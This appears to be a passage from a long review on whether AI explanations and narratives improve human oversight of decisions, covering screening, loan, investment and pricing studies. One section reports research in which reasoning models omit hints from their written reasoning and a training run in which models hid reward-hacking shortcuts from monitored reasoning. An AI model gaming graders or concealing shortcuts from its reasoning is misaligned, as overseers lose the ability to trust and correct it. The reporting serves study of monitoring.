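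Both models of persuasion can account for this pattern. A screener can look in the application for a prototype, but no fact in it settles whether the proposal is "good enough", so a confident argument has more influence on that judgement. The tilt towards rejection is harder to interpret. Okoone's *AI explanations can weaken independent judgment*, a technology firm's summary of the latest version of the paper, attributes it to negativity bias, the tendency to give bad news more weight than good. Rejecting a proposal also commits nobody to anything. But agreement had more room to rise on rejections, since screeners who saw only the suggestion already followed 88% of the suggestions to pass a proposal.

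### Good proposals that screeners rejected

More agreement is harmful only if the suggestions are wrong. To check this, the researchers compared the screeners' decisions with experts' ratings of the proposals. Co-author Charles Ayoubi described the results in ESSEC Knowledge's interview *The Human-AI Oversight Paradox*. When GPT-4 recommended rejecting a proposal that the experts rated highly, screeners who saw only the suggestion overrode it about 80% of the time, while those who also read the narrative overrode it about 40% of the time. The researchers had expected the narratives to help.

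This drop is very large, but it may rest on very few proposals. Across all 28 proposals that GPT-4 would have rejected, narratives raised agreement by only about five points. If they raised it by 40 points on the wrong rejections and not at all on the correct ones, then about an eighth of the rejections were wrong, which is three or four proposals. If narratives also raised agreement with the correct rejections, even fewer were wrong. About twenty people judged each proposal under each condition, so the drop is unlikely to be due to chance differences in who took part, but it could be due to the particular proposals or the texts GPT-4 wrote about them.

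If the drop is real, it would also weaken a common safeguard. At MIT Solve, two people normally screen each proposal independently and meet only if they disagree. If their errors are independent and each person misses a wrong rejection 20% of the time, both miss it 4% of the time. If reading the same persuasive text raises each person's miss rate to 60%, both miss it 36% of the time and nobody discusses the proposal. The experiment tested individuals, not pairs.

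The researchers also recorded mouse clicks in three of the four sessions. When GPT-4 rejected a proposal on objective criteria, screeners who clicked more were more likely to override the rejection, especially if they had a narrative. In the 2024 version, the researchers interpret this as a sign of closer scrutiny, which would support the information-processing view. But they did not assign screeners to click more or less, so, as they acknowledge, people who already doubted a suggestion may have clicked more to find grounds to reject it.

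Reading time may matter as much as clicking. The rationales ran to about 200 words per criterion, so reading all five would take about four minutes, but screeners had a 2.5-minute countdown for each proposal. They spent no longer on a decision with narratives than without, so any time they spent reading GPT-4's text left less time for the application. An honest, neutral text of the same length would have taken just as long to read.

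### How the conclusions changed

The researchers have revised the paper twice and become more critical of narratives. The 2024 version focuses on whether screeners followed the suggestions. It concludes that AI can standardise decisions on objective criteria, but that subjective criteria still need human judgement. It also describes the click data as somewhat encouraging.

The 2025 version, *Narrative AI and the Human-AI Oversight Paradox in Evaluating Early-Stage Innovations*, also measures decision quality. Screeners with AI made better decisions than those without it, but adding narratives brought no further improvement. Agreement with the AI depended on how persuasive the narratives were and how consistent they were across criteria, so the researchers suggest that screeners used coherence as a rule of thumb. They also warn that narratives may lead people to reject unconventional proposals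 with high potential.

By 2026, that warning had become a main finding. *AI explanations may do more harm than good* (Wright, 2026) reports that the revised paper concludes that suggestions alone improve decision quality but narratives do not, even though they increase compliance. The revised paper reports that narratives "substantially" increased the number of good proposals rejected. It attributes this to narratives suppressing "productive overrides", in which a person correctly rejects a bad suggestion, by "substituting persuasive text for independent verification". It also cites the illusion of explanatory depth.

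Okoone adds that narratives reduced the opposite error, in which screeners pass a proposal that the experts would have rejected. The narratives seem to have made people stricter, so they made fewer mistakes of one kind and more of the other. This is probably worse for MIT Solve, because a weak proposal that gets through only takes up some of a reviewer's time, while a good one that is rejected is out of the competition. In fraud detection, where missing a case may be the worse error, the same shift could be useful.

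All three versions analyse the same experiment, so the harsher conclusion comes from new analysis, not more participants. Wright also describes all 228 screeners as experienced evaluators, but fewer than a third were.

Lane and colleagues distinguish their narratives from explanations that expose how a model works. GPT-4 produced its reasoning, rationale and percentage in a single stretch of text, without calculating attributions. The researchers call the result a plausible justification, not an insight into the model's workings, and note that a second run might produce a different verdict. Their experiment is therefore evidence about how fluent text affects people. A screener who saw how much each part of an application had moved the score might have behaved differently.

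### More persuasive text, no more persuasion

If fluent text persuades people, text written to be persuasive should do so even more. Laura Marusich and colleagues tested this in *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* with 320 people recruited online. Half predicted whether a person earned more than a certain income, and the other half whether a secondary-school student would pass a course. Everyone saw a table of facts, such as a student's weekly study time and number of absences, and a prediction from the language model GPT-4o. The model was right about 67–69% of the time on the students and 72–76% on the incomes.

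One group saw only the prediction. The other groups also saw a narrative that the researchers had asked GPT-4o to write in a neutral, somewhat persuasive or extremely persuasive style. The text appeared word by word to discourage skimming. Each participant made 20 decisions and learned after each one whether it was right.

Accuracy did not differ significantly between the four groups. People followed the AI more often with a neutral narrative than with the prediction alone, and somewhat persuasive narratives had a similar but less certain effect. The effect tapered off with extremely persuasive narratives. Participants may have found these unconvincing because some of the language was exaggerated and manipulative. Participants also took much longer to decide after reading them.

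Before collecting data, Marusich and colleagues predicted that more persuasive explanations would lead people to follow the AI more and decide less accurately. Neither prediction held. The experiment therefore counts against the idea that rhetoric is what gets people to accept the AI's suggestions, but it fits the idea that a plain, sensible-looking reason is enough.

The researchers then looked separately at correct and wrong predictions. People given no explanation told them apart fairly well, following correct predictions more often than wrong ones. People given explanations followed both kinds more often, and the increase was at least as large for wrong predictions as for correct ones. The persuasion view predicts roughly this pattern, although the researchers examined it only after their planned tests. More people beat the AI's own accuracy when they saw the prediction alone (30.0%)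 or with a neutral narrative (31.2%) than with either of the two persuasive kinds (22.5% and 23.8%), but these differences could be due to chance.

The unchanged accuracy is less informative than it looks. If each decision is a yes or no, and an explanation makes people follow correct and wrong suggestions k percentage points more often, accuracy changes by

p × k − (1 − p) × k = (2p − 1) × k

where p is the share of suggestions that are right. For a system that is right 70% of the time, following it five points more often raises accuracy by only two points. With 80 people per kind of explanation and 20 decisions each, differences of that size easily arise by chance. The experiment rules out a large benefit or a large harm, but a small one could have gone unnoticed.

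Other researchers have become more cautious about the persuasion view. According to SmarterArticles' *When AI Should Not Explain Itself* (2026), Cohen and colleagues dropped the original title of their study of puzzles and law-school questions, *The Persuasion Paradox*, in August 2026 and reported that the differences in error recovery were not statistically significant.

### Narratives built on attributions

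A language model can also turn an attribution into prose. In the loan example, it might write that the applicant scored 80 mainly because of her good income and partly because of her steady job. Such a narrative starts from a real trace, unlike GPT-4's rationales for MIT Solve.

Lukassen, Herrmann and colleagues (2026), in *Quality Without Usefulness*, tested narratives of this kind on forecasts of one French household's weekly electricity use. They computed SHAP attributions for 60 forecasts and had two language models, GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1, describe the attributions in prose. The same two models, rather than people, then acted as the users and did five kinds of task with and without the narratives. For each task they received the forecast and its input attributes, and in most cases also the SHAP attributions and the system's past accuracy.

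| Task | Correct without narrative | Correct with narrative |
|---|---|---|
| Estimate how far off a forecast is | 41.7% | 39.2% |
| The same task, in a second experiment | 45.0% | 47.9% |
| Predict how changing an attribute affects the forecast | 53.3% | 57.9% |
| Estimate the error of a new forecast after studying five others | 36.4% | 40.5% |
| Recognise a normal forecast as reliable | 95.0% | 98.3% |
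| Recognise a forecast from corrupted data as unreliable | 30.0% | 15.0% |

Only the last difference is statistically significant. The researchers corrupted the data by making past consumption far too low in cold weeks and far too high in warm ones. The forecasting system used these figures, SHAP correctly reported their influence, and the narratives described that influence without mentioning that the figures were odd. Each step accurately reflected the one before, yet the model acting as the user caught only half as many of the bad forecasts. A narrator that pointed out the odd figures might have had the opposite effect.

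The second experiment included a placebo, a narrative about a different week. With it, the models were right 45.8% of the time. Their average confidence on a five-point scale was 3.81 with no narrative, 3.90 with the placebo and 3.95 with the real narrative. Lukassen and colleagues conclude that adding text raised confidence, whatever the text said. The evidence for this is weak, because the placebo's effect fell just short of statistical significance, and in the first experiment adding a narrative to the attributions didn't significantly raise confidence either. The effect on accuracy is also uncertain, since for the task with five worked examples the data are compatible with anything from a small harm to a large benefit.

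The larger limitation is that the judges were language models. Petty, Cacioppo and Langer studied people who were short of time or interest, and a language model that reads its whole prompt isn't short of either in the same way. Lukassen and colleagues accept this and describe their findings as analogues of human behaviour. They suspect the effects would be stronger in people but have not tested this.

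### When following more often is sensible

Defenders of explanations can reply that persuasion is harmless, or even useful, if the system is usually right. Persuasion raises accuracy in yes-or-no decisions whenever p is above one half, by the formula above. A reassuring explanation could have helped the students who kept overriding a forecasting system that was better than they were.

In the electricity example, narratives raised recognition of normal forecasts by 3.3 points and lowered recognition of corrupted ones by 15. If one forecast in twenty is corrupted, narratives raise overall accuracy from 91.8% to 94.1%. They do net harm only if more than about 18% of forecasts are corrupted. This assumes that the 3.3-point gain is real, which is uncertain, and that both errors are equally harmful. An operator who worries mainly about the rare corrupted forecast would still turn the narratives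 off.

*Adjust for Trust* (2025) proposes showing supporting explanations only when the user's trust is low. It hypothesises that users would then reject good advice less often, without an equal increase in accepting bad advice, and would do better than if they always saw an explanation. This would use persuasion where people are too sceptical, but the system would need to detect when they are.

Persuasion alone can't produce complementary performance, however. Suppose a user follows a share a of suggestions, regardless of whether they are right, and answers the opposite in the rest. Her accuracy is then

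a × p + (1 − a) × (1 − p)

With p = 0.7, she is right 58% of the time if she follows 70% of suggestions, 66% if she follows 90%, and 70% if she follows them all. She can match the system's accuracy this way but never exceed it. To do better, she has to tell wrong suggestions from correct ones, and in Marusich and colleagues' experiment this ability seemed to weaken when explanations were shown.

If the aim is only to make people follow a good system, one simpler method than explaining its suggestions is to tell them how often it is right. An accuracy figure that is kept up to date becomes less persuasive if the system gets worse, whereas a language model can write a convincing reason for a bad suggestion as easily as for a good one. Marusich and colleagues cite an experiment in which deceptive explanations from language models changed people's beliefs more often than honest ones did.

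## Does the explanation show what produced the suggestion?

Tracing can expose a mistake only if the explanation names the attributes that produced the suggestion. Suppose a loan officer reads that an applicant scored 80 mainly because of his income, when the score really came from his postcode. The officer checks the income, finds it correct and becomes more confident in a score she hasn't tested. Attributions and written reasons can both mislead her like this, but in different ways.

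### LIME's imitation of the system

LIME fits a weighted sum to the system's scores on made-up variations of one case and takes its attributions from that sum. The attributions therefore describe the system only as well as the sum approximates it. If the score jumps once income passes some threshold, the approximation is poor.

In *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations*, Patel (2026) measured how closely LIME's weighted sum matched the output of a random forest, which averages the answers of many decision trees (here 200). The forest predicted from 1994 US census records whether a person earned more than $50,000, and Patel explained its predictions for 120 people. In the median explanation, the weighted sum accounted for 54.5% of the variation in the forest's output among the made-up cases. In a fifth of the explanations, it accounted for less than half. An officer who sees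 only the weights can't tell how closely the weighted sum matches the forest.

The variations are also random, so two runs on the same person give slightly different weights. Patel compared the order of the attributes between runs using a rank correlation, which is 1 when the orders are identical and about 0 when they are unrelated. The correlation was 0.944 for LIME and 0.997 for SHAP, and both methods usually kept the same top three attributes. Random error was therefore a modest problem at these settings, and more computing reduces it. *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, a survey by Sarpong and Commey (2026), reports that one version of SHAP calculates the values exactly, without sampling, for systems made of decision trees.

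### One score, three correct explanations

Even an exact calculation leaves open what the numbers mean. Take a bank whose system is simple enough to read directly:

score = income in thousands of dollars + 3 × years in current job − 2

An applicant earns $55,000 and has been in her job for nine years, so she scores 55 + 27 − 2 = 80. The average applicant earns $50,000, has four years in the job and scores 60. Among applicants the bank has accepted, the averages are $70,000 and eight years, which give a score of 92. The standard deviation, a measure of typical spread, is $20,000 for income and four years for time in the job.

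This system is a weighted sum, so LIME can reproduce it exactly. In the version Patel used, LIME's weight for an attribute is the change in the score when that attribute rises by one standard deviation. The change is 20 points for income and 12 for the job. SHAP instead multiplies each of the system's weights by how far the applicant is from an average on that attribute.

| Method | Income | Years in job |
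|---|---|---|
| LIME | 20 | 12 |
| SHAP, compared with all applicants | +5 | +15 |
| SHAP, compared with accepted applicants | −15 | +3 |

LIME ranks income first, while SHAP ranks the job first when it compares her with all applicants. When SHAP compares her with accepted applicants, it also ranks income first, but income now counts against her. All three results are correct, because LIME measures how sensitive the score is to each attribute, while SHAP measures how far each attribute moves her score away from that of a comparison group.

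An officer who suspects a typing error needs LIME's numbers, because a wrong income could change the score a lot even when the recorded income is close to average. In the earlier example, the debt that the clerk entered wrongly was recorded at its average, so its SHAP attribution was zero. If the applicant asks why she scored better than most people, the officer needs the second row. The officer can't tell which of these questions a display answers if it shows only "main reason: income".

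### Attributes that move together

When attributes are correlated, the division of credit also depends on how SHAP defines the score when some attributes are unknown. Suppose the file also lists monthly pay, which always rises and falls with yearly income, and the system ignores it. Calculating SHAP values requires a score for the case where monthly pay is known but yearly income is not. One definition averages the score over applicants with the same monthly pay. These applicants also have the same yearly income, so the two attributes split the 5 points for income equally, even though the system doesn't use monthly pay.

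The usual software instead fills in a withheld attribute from other people's files, as if the attributes were unrelated. Yearly income then gets all 5 points and monthly pay gets none. This is closer to what the system computes. But another system that used only monthly pay could give every real applicant the same score as this one does, and monthly pay would then get all 5 points and yearly income none. The officer would see two different reasons for the same decision, although the two attributes carry the same information about the applicant. Sarpong and Commey cite a proof that, when attributes are perfectly correlated, the two definitions can give values that differ by any factor.

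Mixing files also produces people who can't exist, such as a 22-year-old with thirty years in the same job. The system's training data contained no such people, so its scores for them are unreliable, and the attributions depend partly on those scores. Sarpong and Commey explain that a dishonest lender could exploit this by training a system to detect the artificial files that LIME and SHAP submit and score them fairly, while discriminating against real applicants. The explanations would then show no sign of the discrimination.

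### How much explanations disagree

The best-known measurement of disagreement between methods comes from a 2022 study by Satyapriya Krishna and colleagues. According to Sarpong and Commey, it compared six attribution methods on four tasks and found a median rank correlation below 0.5 between explanations of the same prediction. They argue that much of this disagreement arises because the methods calculate different quantities, as LIME and SHAP do in the table above, and so reveals little about the system being explained. They recommend comparing two methods only when both explain the same output, use the same comparison group and treat missing attributes the same way. They also cite a proof that no method can have all of a short list of desirable properties, so a better algorithm won't end the disagreement.

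Attributions can also change when a developer prepares the same data differently. Patel kept the random forest fixed but replaced each person's age with the midpoint of an age range. In the coarsest version, with three ranges of equal width, everyone under about 41 was given an age of 29.2. The forest's yes-or-no answer changed for only 5.8% of people. For the other 94%, SHAP's attribution for age changed by more than its usual random error. The typical shift was about 5% of the total attribution. The top three attributes usually stayed the same.

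SHAP worked properly in this experiment, since the forest did receive a different age. The result still matters to the officer, who doesn't know how the data was prepared. If she uses the attribution as a shortlist of things to check, she will probably check the same things either way. But if she compares the displayed weights with her own, as the second step of the five-step chain requires, part of any mismatch may come from a choice about age ranges.

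The choice of model makes a larger difference. Thackshanaramana (2026), in *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation*, made 93,510 comparisons between pairs of models that gave the same predictions, using 24 datasets. In 35.4% of them, the rank correlation between the two models' SHAP attributions was below 0.5. Models of the same type tended to agree, while models based on decision trees often disagreed with models based on weighted sums. In the paper's example, two models rate a defendant as high risk, but the largest share of the attribution goes to his prior convictions in one model (38%) and to his age in the other (42%).

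Both explanations may be faithful, because the attributions reflect differences between the models. The study counted models as equivalent if they gave the same yes-or-no answers, but the probabilities behind those answers could still differ. A tree-based model can also let an attribute's effect depend on the others, so that experience counts for more in someone with a degree, whereas a weighted sum gives each attribute a fixed effect.

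### Checking whether a trace is true

Researchers test faithfulness indirectly because they have no list of correct attributions to check these methods against. One test removes the attributes with the largest attributions and measures how far the output falls. But removal can create the same impossible inputs as before, and the output may fall only because those inputs are unlike the system's training data. A more careful test retrains the system without those attributes, which takes much more computation. Another test replaces the system's learned weights with random ones. If an explanation hardly changes, it can't have been describing what the system learned. Two older kinds of image heatmap failed this test.

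The most direct test is to add a shortcut to the training data, such as a word that always appears in positive reviews, confirm that the system relies on it, and check whether the explanation ranks it near the top. The experiment with huskies in the snow worked in much the same way. People's judgement of an explanation is a poor substitute, because a heatmap that covers the animal looks right even if the classifier used the background. Sarpong and Commey call agreement with human expectations plausibility, and warn against confusing it with faithfulness. They also report that the tests often rank explanation methods differently, so passing one test is weak evidence that a method is faithful.

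### Reasons written by language models

An attribution at least comes from running the system and recording its output. When a language model justifies an answer afterwards, the reasons it gives need not reflect how it computed that answer.

Many recent models write out their reasoning before they answer. This reasoning is a better candidate for a trace because the answer can depend on it, but it can still leave out something that mattered. Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic tested this in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025). They asked models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a remark that a professor thought the answer was C. If a model switched to the hinted answer, the hint had probably caused the switch, and the researchers checked whether the written reasoning mentioned it. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25% of such cases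 on average, and DeepSeek R1 in 39%. In the other cases, a reader could not have traced the answer to the hint from the written reasoning. Both models date from early 2025, so these rates may not hold for newer ones.

Training can make the omissions more common. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a Google training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts accidentally covered the model's written reasoning. A shortcut here means getting a high mark from an automatic grader without doing the task as intended. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) gives the details in a passage quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026). The run was small and not part of any production model, so the figures don't describe Gemini 4 Argon itself.

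Over the run, words associated with shortcuts became 61% less frequent in the reasoning, while signs of shortcuts in the solutions became 26% more frequent. The share of shortcuts the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. If the number of shortcuts also grew by 26%, for every 100 shortcuts at the start, unmentioned shortcuts rose from about 11 to 46, while mentioned ones fell only from 89 to 80. Someone who judged the model by its reasoning would have thought it was improving. In a comparable run without visible reasoning, mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant, which suggests the penalty caused the decline.

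Google gives this as a reason not to penalise what a model writes in its reasoning. The same worry may apply to explanations for users. Training a model on people's ratings of its explanations rewards reasons that people like to read, and true but embarrassing reasons will tend to score badly. The Google run didn't test this, and pressure from ratings could be much weaker than a direct penalty.

Even at the end of that run, the model mentioned nearly two thirds of its shortcuts, so its reasoning still revealed a lot about its behaviour. OpenAI's *CoT Monitoring* likewise found that a second model was far better at catching cheating on coding tasks when it could read the reasoning than when it saw only actions and outputs. Written reasoning is good evidence of the shortcuts it mentions, but only weak evidence that the model took no others.

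### Evidence about the model and evidence about the case

Whether an explanation has to be faithful to the model depends on what the user wants it for. It does if the officer wants to know why the system gave this applicant 80, because she then needs evidence about the model. If she wants to know whether the applicant is likely to repay, she needs evidence about the case, which doesn't have to be faithful to the model.

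Suppose the system refuses a loan and a language model generates the explanation that the repayments would be $900 a month, while the applicant has $700 left after rent and food. The officer can check both figures in the file. If they are right, she has a good reason to refuse, even if the system actually refused because of the applicant's postcode. Fok and Weld relied on this point when they ranked verifiability above faithfulness for a single decision. The highlighted path through a maze is just as useful if a separate program drew it after the AI had chosen the exit.

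Attributions and arguments therefore expose different errors:

| What is wrong | Faithful attribution | Argument about the case |
|---|---|---|
| A fact in the file is false | Can reveal it if the fact moved the score | Can reveal it if the argument cites the fact |
| The system relies on something improper or accidental, such as gender or snow | Can reveal it | Can leave it out |
| The system lacks an important fact | Offers only the fact's absence as a clue | Can reveal it if the fact contradicts the argument |
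| The stated reasoning contains a bad step | Has no steps to check | Lets the user find the step |

The husky classifier shows why an organisation might need evidence about the model even when a decision is right. If the classifier calls a real wolf a wolf because it is standing in snow, an argument about the shape of its muzzle could be true and would support the right answer. But nobody would learn from that argument that the classifier will mistake the next husky in snow for a wolf. A bank that wants to know whether its system discriminates has the same problem, because every refusal might come with a sound financial argument even if the system refuses some groups more readily than others.

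For a single decision, evidence about the case can be more useful than attributions. In Guo and colleagues' chest X-ray example, an ideal doctor learned more about the disease from similar past patients than from LIME or SHAP attributions. Attributions describe how the system handled this patient's case, which is only indirect evidence about the disease.

Arguments also have a weakness, because the officer can check the claims they contain but not the facts they omit. "She has never missed a payment in six years" may be true of an applicant who took on a huge debt last month. The officer has to look beyond the argument to find that debt, whereas a faithful attribution might have led the officer to it.

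No argument can prove that a borrower will repay. The loan officer has to rely on the system's suggestion for that part of the decision, so she needs to know what the suggestion is based on. Faithful explanations therefore matter most when she has to trust the system most.

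## Do users judge the displayed attributes for themselves or adopt their weights?

Suppose a loan officer has always cared more about a steady job than about income. The bank's system repeatedly shows her that income moved the score more, and after a month she gives income more weight. She may have compared the system's weights with her own knowledge and decided that hers were wrong, or she may have adopted the system's weights without examining them. The tracing theory depends on users making that comparison. An officer who adopts the weights without it will share the system's mistakes and can no longer notice them.

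### Weights in an investment game

Bauer and colleagues ran the most detailed test of this in two experiments, published in 2023, that measured people's weights before and after they saw explanations. In the first, 607 people on an online recruitment platform played an investment game. They always played the investor, who has 10 units of money and can keep them or lend them to a borrower. If the borrower repays, the investor ends up with 20 units, and otherwise with nothing. The borrowers were people from an earlier study who had already committed to repaying or not.

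Investors saw ten facts about each borrower: five broad personality traits, competitiveness, patience, gender, and whether the person had older or younger siblings. Bauer, von Zahn and Hinz wanted facts that help to predict repayment but about which people hold no strong beliefs (*Supplementary material*, the paper's online appendix).

Each participant decided on ten borrowers alone, then on twenty new borrowers with an AI's prediction, then on the original ten again without it. For the twenty new borrowers, 306 participants saw only the prediction, while 301 also saw LIME attributions as red and green bars. The researchers did not tell participants how any decision had turned out or that the last ten borrowers were the same as the first ten.

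Participants never stated their weights, so the researchers inferred them with a regression that used the ten facts to predict whether a participant would invest. If agreeable borrowers received many more investments than disagreeable ones, for example, participants must have given agreeableness a large weight. The effect of the explanations on a weight is its change among participants who saw explanations, minus its change among those who saw only predictions.

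| Trait | What the bars showed | Effect on its weight while people saw the bars | Effect afterwards, without the AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competitiveness | Strong evidence against repayment | +240.0% | +148.6% |
| Patience | Strong evidence for repayment | +94.6% | +59.4% |
| Agreeableness | Almost no effect | −44.7% | No significant change |

Seeing predictions alone had no significant lasting effect on any weight. The bars had a lasting effect only where they supported what participants already believed. Participants treated competitiveness as a bad sign and patience as a good one from the start, and they held both beliefs more strongly afterwards. They initially gave agreeableness the largest weight, reduced it while the bars contradicted them, and raised it again once the bars were gone.

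The explanations made decisions worse. Both groups were right about 60% of the time at first. With the AI's help, accuracy was 63.1% for people who saw only its predictions and 57.5% for people who also saw the explanatory bars. In the last ten decisions, made without the AI, accuracy was 62.7% and 56.5%, respectively.

While the bars were visible, most of the harm to people's decisions involved very competitive borrowers. When the AI predicted that such a borrower would repay, people who saw the bars refused to invest 46.5% of the time, compared with 21.2% for people who saw only the prediction. But the AI had already taken competitiveness into account and still expected repayment, so anyone who refused because of the long red bar was counting competitiveness twice. The most competitive borrowers actually repaid almost as often as the others (77.4% compared with 79.8%).

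These repayment rates also limit what we can conclude from the loss of accuracy. Someone who invested every time would have been right in nearly four cases out of five, more often than the AI, which was right in 69.3%. Anything that made people more cautious was therefore likely to lower their accuracy. The same red bars might have helped if most borrowers in the pool had defaulted. The pool also contained only 50 borrowers.

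### Property professionals and apartment prices

For the second experiment, Bauer and colleagues recruited 153 people who had worked in the German property industry for almost 14 years on average. The participants estimated the price per square metre of apartments that differed in city (Frankfurt or Cologne), whether they had a balcony, and the share of Green voters in the district. One group worked without help, another saw an AI's estimates, and the third saw the estimates with SHAP attributions in euros.

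This time the researchers could measure beliefs directly. Before and after pricing eight apartments in their assigned condition, the professionals used sliders to state how many euros each attribute added or took away. Their beliefs moved by an average of €166 without help, €165 with the estimates alone and €299 with explanations. To find out whether beliefs moved towards the displayed numbers, the researchers treated the later belief as a mixture:

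belief afterwards = a × belief before + (1 − a) × displayed attribution

Explanations shifted about 25 percentage points of weight from the earlier belief to the attribution. For example, if the earlier belief has a weight of a = 0.75, someone who thought a balcony added €200 and repeatedly saw an attribution of €600 would come to think it added €300.

When people were sure of a belief, they gave the displayed attribution a weight of about 0.45 if it pointed in the same direction as their belief and 0.15 if it pointed the other way. When they were unsure, the direction made no significant difference. Bauer and colleagues call this confirmation bias, on the grounds that a rational person would give an explanation equal credit whether or not it matched her belief. That standard is arguably too strict. An experienced agent who is certain that balconies raise prices has some reason to doubt an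 AI that subtracts money for one.

The professionals' pricing in the final task is harder to justify. Each priced one apartment without help in Chemnitz, a mid-sized eastern German city with a very different housing market. In Frankfurt and Cologne, the attributions had added about €650 for a high share of Green voters and subtracted about €610 for a low one.

| Average estimate for Chemnitz (€ per m²) | Low share of Green voters | High share of Green voters |
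|---|---|---|
| Earlier worked without help | 4,752 | 5,231 |
| Earlier saw estimates only | 5,141 | 4,600 |
| Earlier saw estimates and explanations | 3,140 | 6,092 |

Among people who had seen explanations, the two averages were almost €3,000 apart, more than twice the difference that the attributions had displayed for the western cities. The effect came from the professionals whose beliefs about Green voters had changed most. Each person priced only one apartment in Chemnitz, so the averages are rough, and the increase for high shares is only weakly significant. Estimates from people who had seen explanations were no less accurate overall than those of the other groups, but the professionals had carried a pattern into a market for which the AI had no data.

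### How to tell learning from adoption

We would expect a user's weight to move towards the AI's whether she judges the attribute for herself or adopts the AI's weight. If the AI is right about balconies, an agent who comes to agree has a better belief whether or not she thought it through, so the difference between judging and adopting appears when the AI is wrong.

The clearest test would be to show some people false attributions, for example with the sign for balconies reversed, and to estimate 1 − a separately for true and false ones. People who judge the attributions for themselves should give the false ones less weight, while people who adopt them should give both the same weight. Bauer and colleagues showed only the real output of their explanation methods, so their estimate of 25 points can't distinguish judging from adopting.

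Other evidence from their experiments is less direct. Someone who understands why an attribute matters should know where it stops mattering, and the Chemnitz estimates suggest that many of the professionals didn't. Learning should also improve later decisions, but in the investment game, people who had seen explanations did worse afterwards. They had no fair chance to learn that competitive borrowers were a good risk, though, because nobody told them which borrowers had repaid.

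The results don't fit pure adoption either, since the investors went back to agreeableness and the confident professionals resisted what contradicted them. People seem to have adopted weights selectively, taking most from the AI where they already agreed with it. Selective adoption is bad for catching mistakes. If the loan officer and the bank's system both overrate steady jobs, each explanation will make her surer of that error. If only she overrates them and is confident about it, the explanation will barely change her mind.

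### When intuition leads people to override the AI

Weights that researchers infer from decisions don't show what people were thinking. For *Understanding the Role of Human Intuition on Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2023), Chen, Liao and colleagues asked 26 people to think aloud. Half judged from a short profile whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year, and half guessed a person's profession from an online biography. After judging 16 cases alone, participants saw the same cases with an AI's predictions. The AI was right in ten of them. Eight cases came with LIME attributions and eight with two similar past cases, each showing the AI's prediction and the true answer.

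People overrode the AI for three kinds of reason. Some had a strong view of the answer itself. One participant knew that truck drivers can earn a lot and said, "I'm actually going to ignore the AI prediction." Others disagreed with how the AI had used an attribute, for example because they thought it gave age too little weight. Others saw a sign that the AI was unreliable in this case, most often that it had been wrong about both of the similar cases.

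The table combines the two tasks and shows how often the final answer was right.

| AI's prediction | Participant's own earlier answer | Right with attributions | Right with similar cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Right | 13 of 31 (42%) | 24 of 38 (63%) |
| Wrong | Wrong | 3 of 47 (6%) | 10 of 40 (25%) |
| Right | Right | 89 of 95 (94%) | 88 of 88 (100%) |
| Right | Wrong | 25 of 35 (71%) | 26 of 42 (62%) |

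When the AI was wrong and its attributions were shown, people who had known the right answer gave it up more than half the time. In recordings of eight of these 18 cases, they admitted to having only a weak intuition and deferred to the AI. In six, they agreed with the explanation, sometimes after looking at only part of it. In the other four, all involving biographies, they disagreed with the explanation, for example because the highlighted words seemed meaningless, but followed the AI anyway. These four cases are hard to reconcile with the tracing theory, because the participants compared the AI's reasons with their own and noticed a mismatch, but didn't act on it.

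The layout may have contributed, because the highlights lay on top of the biography. One participant described their approach as "scan the pink, scan the blue" instead of reading more. The form of the information may also have mattered. Participants often combined facts, for example by working out someone's career stage from age, education and occupation, but separate bars for age and education don't show what the two mean together. When people were asked to judge each number separately, they sometimes objected to a trivial weight and rejected a correct prediction.

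The similar cases left people freer to form their own view, and they also gave a useful warning when the AI had been wrong about both of them. In those instances, participants whose original answer was right kept it 13 times out of 15. The warning never appeared when the AI's prediction was right. It worked because it showed the AI's past mistakes, which attributions don't.

Chen and colleagues describe their statistics as exploratory, and most participants had considerable experience with machine learning. No group saw predictions without explanations, so the study can't show how many right answers participants abandoned because of the attributions and how many because of the prediction itself.

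### Adding up the bars

Two recent projects turn such strategies into computer models and test the models against people's choices. In *CoAX*, Bin Rawshan, Wang and Lim (2026) studied how people use explanations to predict an AI's answer without seeing it, a task researchers often use to measure understanding. Twenty students described their reasoning aloud, and 335 people then did the task online with data about wines, forests or incomes.

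Everyone in the student group who saw attributions settled on the same method, which was to add up the bars for each side, often looking only at the longest. As a formula,

P(first answer) = σ(ζ × Σ aᵣ)

where aᵣ is the attribution of attribute r, σ turns the sum into a probability, and ζ measures how sharply a person responds to it. When the screen showed only how important each attribute was, without a direction, people used a mixture of methods. Some treated the importance scores as if they were facts about the case, and others gave up on the explanation.

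Adding up the bars works well for predicting the AI's answer, because the attributions are built to sum to it. A person can therefore score highly on this common test of understanding without judging any of the weights. For the loan officer, adding up the bars is nearly useless, because it only gives her the score already on the screen, and she never asks whether income deserved so much weight.

Memory of the bars faded quickly for many people. When the explanations disappeared, between 32% and 65% of those who had practised with attributions kept adding them up from memory, depending on the data. The others went back to watching a few attributes that had seemed to matter. In the model, people recall earlier cases, and each recalled case counts in proportion to

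e^(−α × distance) / √(time since they saw it)

where distance measures how different the earlier case was and α how much such differences matter to the person. A case from four minutes ago counts half as much as an equally similar one from a minute ago. This may help to explain why the shifts in Bauer and colleagues' investment game were smaller once the bars had gone.

The model closely reproduced average accuracy, but it may not be better than cruder models. Two general-purpose machine-learning models fitted the attribution group better on a measure that penalises complexity.

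Bin Rawshan, Wang and Lim (2026), in *Rules or Weights?*, compared two ways of describing a whole system: a list of fixed weights, and a tree of if-then rules. They identified seven strategies and assumed that people choose among them by

value of a strategy = chance of being right − γ × time it takes

where γ is the value a person puts on her time. This is the effort–accuracy trade-off of the cost-benefit view, applied to reading the explanation itself. The model often preferred rules to weights when both were on offer, even where weights were slightly more accurate, because following a rule took about nine seconds and judging by weights about eleven.

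In the accompanying experiment with 340 people, rules were harder to remember than weights. On the mushroom data, people predicted the AI's answer correctly 78.7% of the time with the rules in view and 63.9% without them. On the wine data, the figures were 74.8% and 63.9%. Hiding the weights made no significant difference on either dataset. People therefore seem to remember weights better, which makes them more likely to adopt the weights, though doing so is not always more useful. On the mushroom data, people predicted correctly only 65.6% of the time even with the weights in view.

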